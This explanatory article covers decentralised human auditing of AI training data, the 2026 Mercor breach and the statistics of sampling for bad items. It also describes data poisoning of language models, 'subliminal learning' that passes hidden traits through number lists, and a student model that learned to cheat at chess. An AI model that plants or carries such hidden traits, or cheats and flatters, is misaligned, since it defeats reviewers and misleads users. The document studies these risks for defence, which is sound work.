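# Decentralised networks of human reviewers for auditing AI training data

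## Who checks AI training data, and where the checking depends on one party

A decentralised review network is a group of people who answer to no single employer and check the data used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on a few specialist suppliers for much of the material that humans write, label or rank for their models, and the supplier often checks the material too. If the supplier does careless work or has a security breach, the developer may have no other check on the data, and the public has none. A network would divide the checking among many people and organisations, so that none of them could falsify the results or stop the work alone.

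### The data and the people who check it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from different data at different stages. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer on the labour behind these models, describes three stages. A model first learns to predict text from enormous collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Nobody can read all of this, so people check samples and automatic filters handle the rest. The model then learns from demonstrations, which are questions paired with answers that a person considers right. Finally, it learns from preference rankings, in which a person compares several answers to one question and marks the best.

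Developers have since added grading rubrics. A computer can test whether a program runs, which gives a model clear feedback on its code, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Developers therefore pay professionals to write down what good work contains. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese news feature, follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who did this for Mercor, a supplier in San Francisco. She joined several hundred people who invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. One task took hours, and workers later in the process reviewed the result.

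Each web page, demonstration, ranked pair or rubric is an *item*, and items can be flawed in different ways. A web page may contain text that an attacker planted. A demonstration may be wrong, or its writer may have pasted it from a chatbot. A ranking may favour an answer because it flatters the user. Mistakes in a rubric probably have the widest effect, since a developer can use one rubric to grade thousands of a model's attempts.

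An *annotator* produces a label, ranking or example, while a *reviewer* judges whether an existing item is acceptable. The two jobs can look alike on screen. Katya, for example, scored users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Although she was checking a machine's answers, her scores were new labels, which somebody else would have had to audit. A reviewer who sees the annotator's choice may also simply go along with it. One remedy is to hide the choice, have the reviewer label the item afresh and compare the two labels, but this costs about as much as producing the original label.

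### One preference pair, from task to training set

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to give better advice about medicines. It takes a question from its stored user conversations, about whether a person on blood-pressure tablets can take ibuprofen, and has its current model write two answers. Answer A is a short yes. Answer B explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these drugs, and suggests asking a pharmacist. At this point only the developer holds the question and answers. It also writes the guidelines, perhaps with the supplier's help, and one sentence in them can decide which answer is preferred. For example, an instruction to mark down "needless warnings" would push even careful annotators towards A.

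The pair then goes to the supplier's platform, or the supplier's workers log in to the developer's. The supplier has recruited these workers, pays them, and decides which of them sees the question. An annotator prefers B. Reviewing every pair would be expensive, so the supplier picks one finished pair in ten for review, including this one. Three reviewers, called the pair's *panel*, check the ranking. Two accept it and one objects, so the supplier's software passes the pair by majority rule. The developer receives a record with the question, both answers and the mark in favour of B, and adds it to the training set, possibly after running its own filters. The developer may also receive a summary of how many pairs the reviewers rejected, while outsiders normally receive nothing.

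Practice varies between companies, but even this simplified route contains six functions that one party can control.

| Function | Who typically performs it | What can happen if that party fails |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the data | Developer, supplier or both | Items change or vanish after review, or a thief copies them |
| Choosing the sample | Supplier | Bad batches never reach a reviewer |
| Writing the guidelines | Developer, sometimes with the supplier | Every reviewer applies the same mistaken standard |
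| Recruiting and paying | Supplier | Reviewers who object too often get no more work, or all work stops |
| Combining the votes | Supplier's software | A false count overturns honest votes |
| Publishing the result | Developer, if anyone | Unwelcome findings stay private |

Any of the six can be a *single point of failure*, meaning one party or component whose error, corruption or loss defeats the whole check. For example, a hundred honest and skilful reviewers cannot find bad items that the supplier has kept out of the sample.

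### What decentralisation means

Each of the six functions has a score, which is the smallest number of independent parties that would have to fail or conspire to defeat it. A function with a score of one is centralised, and a review is decentralised when all six functions score above one. The lowest score describes the whole review, because a sensible attacker would target the weakest function.

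The number of conspirators needed also depends on whether the attacker wants to forge a result or block one. Suppose five organisations each tally the votes, and a result stands only when *q* of them sign it. Forging a result takes *q* conspirators, while blocking one takes 5 − *q* + 1, which leaves only *q* − 1 organisations to sign. With *q* = 3, both figures are three. With *q* = 5, forgery requires all five organisations, but any one of them can block a result. Raising *q* therefore makes forgery harder and obstruction easier, so designers have to decide which concerns them more.

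Ownership ties make it harder to count how many reviewing companies are independent. OpenAI moved to phase out its work with the supplier Scale AI after Scale struck a deal with Meta, a competitor, as Metz reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). The chip designer Nvidia, which pays Mercor to help develop its models, has discussed investing in Mercor, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor at a $20 Billion*. Two reviewing companies with a common owner should count as one party, and there is reason to doubt a supplier's review of data from a customer that partly owns it.

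A large workforce can still depend on one company. Mercor (2026) reports that its own pool has nearly five million experts, and 凤凰网 cites the company's figure of about 30,000 professionals working in a given week, but Mercor decides who works, on what, and for how much. One worker, Katya, never learned whose model she was training, because her managers spoke only of "the client". Her project stopped without warning two days after she started. Privacy International describes similar conditions on older platforms, where algorithms allocate tasks and set pay, and code names hide a project's purpose. Some Kenyan workers for one such platform, Remotasks, did not know that Scale AI owned it. When Remotasks left Kenya, workers there reported that it still owed them wages. People in this position can hardly tell whether their objections reach the developer.

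### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 an intruder got into Mercor's systems while the company was serving several competing laboratories. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) names Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as clients. AI model companies accounted for about 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

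The attack reached Mercor through two other software projects. A group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, and used it to obtain the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The group then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stole passwords and access keys from machines that installed them. The Next Web reported that these versions were released on 27 March and stayed online for roughly 40 minutes. But Mercor told workers in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March, so the release must have come earlier.

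Accounts differ on what the intruders took. Mercor confirmed that personal data was downloaded. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed up to four terabytes, and The Next Web compiled a breakdown from court filings and the hackers' statements: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The laboratories worried more about their methods, since Mercor may have held their data selection criteria and labelling protocols. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) treated reports of leaked customer datasets as unconfirmed. In June Mercor said the effect on customer information was "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms. Nobody has reported that the intruders altered labels or votes, so on the evidence so far the breach exposed confidential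 information but left the training data intact.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. The pause was still in force in late July, according to 茄子, but Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta ended the relationship after a security review. Mercor stated in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which seems to conflict with Meta's pause unless Mercor leaves Meta out of that group. In November, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion. His announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, explains that laboratories and ordinary businesses use the same network of experts. Mercor also hopes to win Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's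 *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. More laboratories may therefore share this supplier than did before the breach.

In June, Mercor wrote to the workers affected by its data breach and offered them 24 months of credit monitoring. It said the breach affected "a very limited subset" of its experts but gave no number, while one class action put the figure at more than 40,000 people. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, counted at least seven lawsuits. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, alleges that Mercor had gathered recorded interviews, facial biometrics, background checks, tax and bank details and screenshots of workers' computers on one platform. Mercor denies wrongdoing and says it complies with the law.

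### What a decentralised design would change

If several independent organisations had shared this work, a break-in at one would have exposed only what it held, and Meta could have dropped that organisation and continued with the others. An intruder who wanted to change verdicts rather than just steal files would have had to compromise several organisations at once. If each organisation had vetted its own reviewers, each would also have held fewer interviews and identity documents.

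Leaks of the items themselves could become more common, however, because more people would hold them. If, for example, every holder had a 2 per cent chance of a breach in a given year, independently of the rest, one company holding everything would have a 2 per cent chance of losing everything. If fifty organisations instead shared the items equally, with five seeing each item, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The chance of any particular item leaking would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent, because five organisations would hold it. Small losses would become routine, although a total loss would be very unlikely. That may be a bad trade-off for users' private conversations, or for guidelines that a laboratory regards as a trade secret. The developer could hold back its most sensitive items, but then nobody outside would check them.

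Spreading the work also gives little protection against a fault in software that everyone uses. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. If all the reviewers in a network ran the same program, one malicious update could reach them all, however many employers they had.

A network that admits strangers also has to prevent one person from posing as many. The obvious method is to collect identity documents, but that would create another store of personal data like the one the intruders raided at Mercor. If data leaks, a loose network may have nobody to notify the people affected or answer to a court, as a company can.

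### Fixing a record without revealing it

Some tampering can be detected without handing out more copies of the data. A *hash commitment* is a short string that a party publishes in advance to fix a record while keeping its contents hidden. The string is computed by a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. Its output begins with 2cf24dba for the text "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore publish a dataset's hash before the review begins. If the developer later changes a single label, anyone who obtains the new file and recomputes the hash will get a different string.

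A reviewer adds a long random number to her vote before hashing it, for instance "pair 4172, reject" followed by the number. Without the number, a colleague could hash the two likely answers, "accept" and "reject", and see which one matches. She publishes the hash at once, and discloses the vote and the number only after the rest of the panel has committed. This prevents her colleagues from copying her vote and prevents her from changing it after seeing theirs, but it does not show that she read the pair before voting.

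### Process, accuracy and safety

A completed review can support three quite different claims, and a developer that has earned one of them may be tempted to advertise another.

*Process assurance* means that the review followed its published rules: the required number of reviewers saw each sampled item, nobody changed a vote and the count was correct. Commitments and signed records can supply most of the evidence, and some designs also require deposits that reviewers lose if they break the rules.

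*Accuracy assurance* means that the verdicts are right, and it needs evidence from outside the votes, such as items whose answers experts have already settled. In the ibuprofen example, if the guidelines required reviewers to mark down warnings, all three might reject the ranking in favour of B. The panel would then have rejected the better answer, even though every hash matched its vote and the count was correct.

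*Safety assurance* concerns how the trained model behaves, which accurate verdicts on the data do not establish. The developer may have trained on different data, and only separate proof can rule that out. A model can also learn a harmful habit from items that are each acceptable. For example, ten thousand individually defensible rankings can slightly favour agreement with the user and so teach the model to flatter. The model's behaviour also depends on the training method and on the tools and instructions that people later give it, none of which a data reviewer sees. Evidence of safety has to come from tests of the model itself, though an accurate data review can help testers decide where to look.

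## How much data must be reviewed to find bad items

In the ibuprofen example, the supplier sent one finished pair in ten to reviewers. That could be far too many or far too few, depending on the *prevalence*, *p* (the share of items in the dataset that are bad), and the *sensitivity*, *s* (the probability that a reviewer who sees a bad item flags it).

### The chance of finding at least one

Draw one item at random. It is bad with probability *p*, and the reviewer then flags it with probability *s*, so a single draw exposes a bad item with probability *ps* and fails to do so with probability 1 − *ps*. The chance that *n* independent draws all fail is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

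1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item, reviewers must check *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *ps*) items, where *p* is the prevalence of bad items and *s* is the reviewers' sensitivity. When *ps* is small, *n* is roughly 3/(*ps*), so halving either the prevalence or the sensitivity about doubles the number of items to review.

| Prevalence | Items needed for 95% confidence, *s* = 1 | Items needed, *s* = 0.7 |
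|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |
| 0.0025% (250 in 10 million) | about 120,000 | about 171,000 |

Raising the confidence level to 99 per cent increases the required sample by about half. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so a sample of 299 items works as well for 100 million items as for 100,000, provided that 1 per cent are bad in both. Small datasets need smaller samples because each item read noticeably reduces the number left unread. If a dataset has 1,000 items and ten are bad, reviewing 258 is enough.

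Veterinary authorities use the same calculation to look for disease in animals. *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017*, a European review of the search for a tapeworm, describes one country that assumed a prevalence of 1 per cent and a test sensitivity of 0.78. On those assumptions, the country needed 383 samples from a population of 380,000. The reviewers doubted the sensitivity figure and repeated the calculation with 0.76, which raised the requirement to 393. The country had collected 696 samples, enough to meet either requirement.

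If at least 1 per cent of a dataset's items are bad, a perfect reviewer who reads 299 random items has at most a 5 per cent chance of finding no bad ones. A clean sample of that size is therefore evidence that fewer than 1 per cent are bad, but a large dataset may still contain thousands of bad items. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that, for animal disease, certainty would require a perfect test of every individual.

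The claim also depends on the reviewed items being drawn at random. In the tapeworm survey, volunteer hunters supplied the samples, mostly from the south of the country, where the animals were densest. A data supplier that chooses which of its items are reviewed has a stronger reason than a hunter to avoid the bad ones. The supplier should therefore have no control over the draw, and the developer should freeze the dataset beforehand.

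Drawing whole batches instead of single items also weakens the result. Suppose one careless annotator produced all the bad items, in batches of 100. A sample of 30 batches contains 3,000 items but gives only 30 chances of finding that annotator's work.

### When the bad items are few

An attacker may need only a few bad items, far fewer than ordinary carelessness tends to leave. A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that roughly the same small number of malicious documents can compromise models of different sizes (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

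Suppose an attacker has placed 250 bad documents in a corpus of 10 million, a prevalence of 0.0025 per cent. A perfect reviewer must read about 120,000 documents, or 1.2 per cent of the corpus, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At two minutes per document, this takes 4,000 hours. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.7 must read about 171,000 documents.

The share that must be read stays at 1.2 per cent whatever the size of the corpus, because a reader who covers that share misses each bad document with probability 0.988, and misses all 250 with probability 0.988^250, or about 0.05. The number of documents to read grows with the corpus, which favours the attacker. A corpus of a billion documents would require 12 million readings and 400,000 hours, but the attacker would still have written only 250 documents.

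Removing every bad document would require far more reading than finding one. The sample of 120,000 would contain only three of the 250 on average. For a 95 per cent chance that a random sample contained all of them, reviewers would have to read 99.98 per cent of the corpus. Even if they read the whole corpus once, at a sensitivity of 0.7 they would miss about 75, probably the most skilfully disguised.

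Finding one bad document is valuable because it can lead to others. If the document contains an odd phrase or came from a particular website, a computer can search the whole corpus for that phrase or site within hours. An attacker could defeat this search by varying the wording and spreading the documents over many sites. Reviewers would then have proof of an attack but no practical way to remove the rest of the documents.

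### Estimating prevalence despite false alarms

So far reviewers have made only one kind of mistake, which is to miss bad items. They also reject good ones. *Specificity*, *c*, is the probability that a reviewer passes a good item, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − *c*. The share of items that reviewers flag, *f*, combines correct flags with false alarms:

*f* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives in the same way:

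*p* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Suppose reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95 read 10,000 random items and flag 630, or 6.3 per cent. Correcting for the reviewers' errors gives an estimated share of bad items of (0.063 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.013 / 0.65, or 2 per cent. The sample would then contain about 200 bad items, of which reviewers caught 140 and missed 60. The other 490 flags, more than three quarters of the total, would be false alarms.

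The correction depends on accurate values for sensitivity and specificity. If the true specificity were 0.96, the same 630 flags would imply a prevalence of 3.5 per cent. At 0.94, they would imply 0.5 per cent. An error of one percentage point in specificity therefore matters more here than sampling error, which gives a 95 per cent margin of about 0.7 points either way. Most of the usual methods for calculating such margins treat sensitivity and specificity as known, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Rogan and Gladen's method allows for uncertainty in both, but its intervals perform poorly.

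Both figures must also stay constant during the review. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of pandemic testing, states this condition for the same estimator. The figures can shift when reviewers get tired, when guidelines change, or when an attacker writes items that are harder to spot than the gold questions used to measure the reviewers' sensitivity. In the extreme case where *s* + *c* = 1, reviewers flag good and bad items at the same rate, so their flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

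False alarms also undermine the detection formula, because a flag no longer proves that the dataset contains bad items. With a specificity of 0.95, a clean sample of 299 items would produce about 15 flags. Reviewers can allow for this by raising the alarm only when the number of flags exceeds a cut-off, an approach that *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes for imperfect tests, but this requires a much larger sample. At a prevalence of 1 per cent and a sensitivity of 0.7, reviewers would flag 5.65 per cent of items, against 5 per cent in a clean dataset. Telling these rates apart, with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction, takes roughly 13,000 items, compared with 427 if there were no false alarms.

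Sending every flag to an expert requires much less reviewing. A sample of 427 items would produce about 24 flags, and if the expert is reliable, one confirmed flag is enough to show that the data contains bad items. But a decentralised network would then depend on whoever employs the expert, so it would ideally use experts from several organisations.

### Sampling each group separately

A single figure for the share of bad items can hide large differences between parts of a dataset. A recent example is RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which researchers use to train and test software that sorts documents into 16 types. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a human review of every label. Seven volunteer students spent about two years on the review, and the project lead rechecked every label they rejected or doubted.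 The reviewers found that 10.5 per cent of the labels were wrong. The error rate was 1.5 per cent for résumés but 31.3 per cent for letters, largely because many pages labelled as letters were memos or fitted none of the 16 types.

In *stratified sampling*, reviewers divide the dataset into groups, such as languages, sources or annotators, and draw a random sample from each. This mainly helps with small groups. If a dataset of a million items has 1,000 in Swahili, a random sample of 2,995 from the whole dataset would include about three of them, too few to judge the Swahili. Drawing 258 from the Swahili items alone gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad item if ten of the 1,000 are bad. Volunteers who audited multilingual web collections checked each language separately.

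Sampling each group separately makes the guarantee apply to each group, but it requires reviewing more items. A dataset with 100 large groups would need 299 items from each, or 29,900 in total, to support the 1 per cent claim for every group. To estimate the overall prevalence, the reviewers must then weight each group's result by its share of the dataset. Otherwise the Swahili items would count far too heavily.

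Even a careful stratified sample can underestimate the error rate. Larson's earlier study of RVL-CDIP sampled 1,000 training pages from each of the 16 types and estimated an error rate 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points lower than the full review later found for the same part of the collection. Sampling error explains only about 0.4 points of the gap. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more of its borderline cases, and that some errors become apparent only across many documents. For example, press releases were filed under both "news article" and "presentation", which no one could have noticed from a single press release. If they are right, splitting a dataset among hundreds of reviewers who each see a few dozen items would make such errors harder to find.

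### Aiming reviewers with automated filters

Most items in a random sample are good, so reviewers can save a great deal of labour by having software pick out suspicious ones. Suppose a dataset of a million items contains 10,000 bad ones, and a filter flags 50,000 items, of which 2,000 are bad. Bad items make up 4 per cent of the flagged items, compared with 1 per cent of the whole dataset, so a reviewer who makes no mistakes needs to check only 74 flagged items to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad one. But if reviewers checked and cleaned all 50,000, the dataset would still contain 8,000 bad items, and checking the flagged items would not reveal them.

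A random sample protects against any kind of bad item that reviewers can recognise, anywhere in the data, while a sample selected by a filter protects only against the kinds the filter catches. An attacker who can obtain the filter may test documents against it and submit only those that pass. It is therefore sensible to split the review budget between flagged items and a random sample of the rest, and to report the two results separately.

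Northcutt and colleagues (2021) made the targeted approach well known with *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used *confident learning*, which flags a label when a model trained on the data confidently predicts a different one, and then had people check the flagged labels. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. The figure is a minimum because people did not look for errors the algorithm missed.

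RVL-CDIP shows how large that gap can be. Larson and Leach ran confident learning with eleven models on the test portion, where people had found 11.8 per cent of labels wrong or doubtful. The method estimated that only 2 to 6 per cent were bad. It was still reasonably useful for guiding reviewers, because 40 to 57 per cent of the pages it flagged had a bad label, three to five times the background rate. But the flagged pages contained only 10.5 to 22.8 per cent of all bad labels, and the most accurate model found the fewest. The models had learned the pattern in these errors, such as memos labelled as letters. A filter trained on the data it is supposed to check may therefore be worst at finding consistent mistakes, including those caused by a faulty guideline.

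*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) also flags test questions for review, by comparing many language models' answers. If models that do well overall tend to get a question wrong while weaker ones get it right, the official answer is suspect. On nine benchmarks, up to 84 per cent of the questions flagged this way proved to be flawed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier annotators had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and none of the methods tested found every bad question.

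*IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of Islamic scholarship, used automated signals to pick 462 questions for a second look by experts, who corrected 112 and left 350 unchanged. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports that its signals caught between 22 and 44 per cent of the flaws that experts had identified in a sample of multiple-choice questions, though there were only nine. It recommends using the signals to decide what people read first, which seems right.

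The largest reported saving comes from Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*. These two datasets pair English sentences with translations into formal logic, and human checkers found about 42 per cent of the translations wrong in the parts they examined. The researchers then had a language model judge each translation and propose a replacement for any it rejected or doubted. They calculate that a reviewer who started with the doubtful cases would bring the FOLIO data to 90 per cent accuracy after reviewing about 20 per cent of it, compared with 76 per cent for someone reviewing the original data in random order. Part of the saving comes from the model's replacements, and the calculation assumes a reviewer who never makes a mistake. It also depends on the model rarely rejecting a correct translation, which the researchers advise checking on a small sample before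 relying on it elsewhere.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes an audit that could suit a network that wants to limit how many people hold the data. The data's owner computes certain numbers from the trained model and its training examples, so the examples never leave the owner. In some settings, the error rate estimated from these numbers was between 54 and 96 per cent of the true rate. That could be accurate enough to decide which datasets deserve human review, but the owner could falsify the numbers.

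### Faults that no reader can see

Everything above assumes that a bad item looks bad to somebody. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case where it doesn't, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes their experimental design and repeats part of it.

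The experiment starts with two copies of one language model. The researchers instruct one copy, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and then ask it to do something unrelated, such as continue a list of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers. The researchers then fine-tune the other copy, the student, by training it a little further on the remaining lists. A control student gets the same training on numbers from a model with no such instruction. The researchers then ask both students questions such as "What is your favourite animal?"

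In the original study, student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline did when their teacher model favoured owls. The effect also appeared with computer code and written-out mathematical reasoning. A teacher model with broadly harmful tendencies passed them on through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the main result in openly available models but found that it varied widely. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. For some animals, the student became less likely than the control to name the teacher's favourite. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's number lists from the control's. It scored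 0.53 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Numbers make up a small part of training data, so it matters whether ordinary prose can carry such a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates, and an AI judge removed any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. The student's preference for dolphins was still 19 points above the control's, and 18 points above it when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested. No person checked the paraphrases systematically, so a careful human reader might have noticed something the AI judge did not.

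More complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher trained to count letters that wrote answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27 to 60 per cent. Another student, trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess, cheated in 58 per cent of games, up from 11 per cent before training. That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word or number, which hold more information than the finished text in an ordinary dataset, so the letter-counting result is the better guide to what such a dataset could do.

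Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended on the opening instructions. One student model named wolves in 50 per cent of answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, and in 13 per cent when given none. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer after training all of a very small model, so LoRA cannot be essential.

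Researchers also disagree about whether teacher and student must be copies of the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through numbers between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models with different starting points, training data, sizes and designs. The findings may well be compatible, because the transfer Tang and colleagues found between different models was usually weak. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students beat every control, typically by 35 points. When the two differed in both starting point and order of training data, 19 per cent did, typically by less than one point. Number lists thus seem most dangerous when a developer trains a model on text from a closely related model, which is common practice.

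Preference rankings may be an exception. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that only selects from existing pairs of answers. It scores each pair by how far a hidden instruction, such as to flatter the user, would push a model towards the preferred answer, and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. In one test the researchers selected 25,000 pairs from 740,000. Earlier work had found that such pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but that training on them still produces the behaviour, even in a different model. Every pair could be a genuine ranking that any panel would accept, because the fault is in which pairs were selected.

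In the detection formula, *s* is close to zero. If *s* is zero, 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ is zero for every *n*, even when the teacher wrote the entire dataset and *p* is 1. Larger panels do not help either, since ten reviewers who cannot see a fault will all miss it. AI reviewers may do no better. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which models shown hundreds or thousands of these examples could not name the hidden trait. Its own analysis found traces of the trait in the model's internal calculations, but the researchers doubt that they could have interpreted them without knowing what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes the same limitation in existing methods of prevention.

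People can still check where the data came from. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each item and testing that model, the teacher, for unwanted traits. A review network could verify those records and look for chatbot text in data that a supplier sold as human work. Testing the teacher is not enough on its own, though. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' training documents were worded, so a reviewer may need to see those documents as well.

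## How accurate individual reviewers are, and how often they use AI

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that reviewers catch either all or 70 per cent of the bad items they read. In two of the experiments described below, people caught between 30 and 70 per cent. At 30 per cent, a network would have to read about 1,000 items, rather than the 427 needed at 70 per cent, to support the same claim about a dataset in which 1 per cent of items are bad.

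Researchers can measure accuracy only on items whose answers they already know. Elsewhere they measure how often two reviewers agree, which can be misleading when nearly every item is fine. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they remember about a person, two annotators gave the same answer to one question about 199 of 200 pairs of test situations. Researchers often correct such figures for luck with *Cohen's kappa*:

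κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0, as it is when one reviewer accepts everything and the other rejects a single item. The two had agreed only on items to accept. Similarly, two reviewers who accept every item unread will agree perfectly, whatever the data contains.

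### Facts, preferences and specialist work

People are fairly consistent about plain facts. For *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators judged whether 49 claims from AI search tools were supported, and agreed on 87.8 per cent. If each was right with probability *a* and they made mistakes independently, they would agree on a two-way choice with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². That puts *a* at about 93.5 per cent. If they tended to make the same mistakes, their accuracy was lower.

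Preferences are much less stable. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80 per cent among its annotators on 300 samples, which is high for this kind of work. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference rankings. Their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time.

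People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of them. When they had first called one answer "slightly better", they preferred it again in only 17 of 29 cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found similar inconsistencies in two widely used datasets and attributed them to typical annotators rather than to a few careless ones.

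A preference also does not show that an answer is correct. In an experiment for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared 96 pairs of answers and judged the two answers equally good in 39 pairs. In 41 of the other 57 pairs (72 per cent), they preferred the answer that a language model had scored as more correct.

In Wu's main experiment, participants chose between two answers. After some choices, they had to justify the answer they had rejected, which appeared under a heading saying they had selected it. They failed to notice 91 per cent of 200 such swaps. One participant, who had picked an answer explaining why Lucifer is associated with the planet Venus, praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, though it contained factual errors. The swaps were harder to spot because the page did not show the two answers side by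 side. Even so, the result strengthens the case for hiding the annotator's choice from reviewers.

Specialists do not necessarily agree more. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, had people from the relevant occupations rank pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. They agreed 71 per cent of the time, and each comparison took over an hour on average. At that pace, one reviewer would need more than ten working weeks to read 427 items once. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 samples of emotional support from chatbots. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 on how well the chatbot soothed the user but 0.40 on a quality labelled "endorse".

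Reviewers appear less accurate when tested on questions with known answers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports written by AI. Each specialist had proposed the research questions and had published in the field. A quarter of the claims were gold questions, and four out of five of those contained an error that the researchers had planted. The specialists labelled 60.8 per cent of the gold questions correctly, so they must have missed at least about a quarter of the planted errors, even if they misjudged every sound claim.

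### Expertise, time and guidelines

Huang's specialists missed errors even though they knew their subjects. They did far better on the gold questions later, when an AI system gave them evidence to weigh. Much of their difficulty was therefore probably in finding the evidence, since checking a single claim of this kind can take hours. A network that recruits experts but pays them for only five minutes per item may gain little from their expertise.

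Long sessions probably make reviewers less accurate, but none of these experiments measured the effect of fatigue by comparing fresh reviewers with tired ones. A network could easily measure it by spreading gold questions evenly through each session and comparing accuracy on the early ones with accuracy on the late ones.

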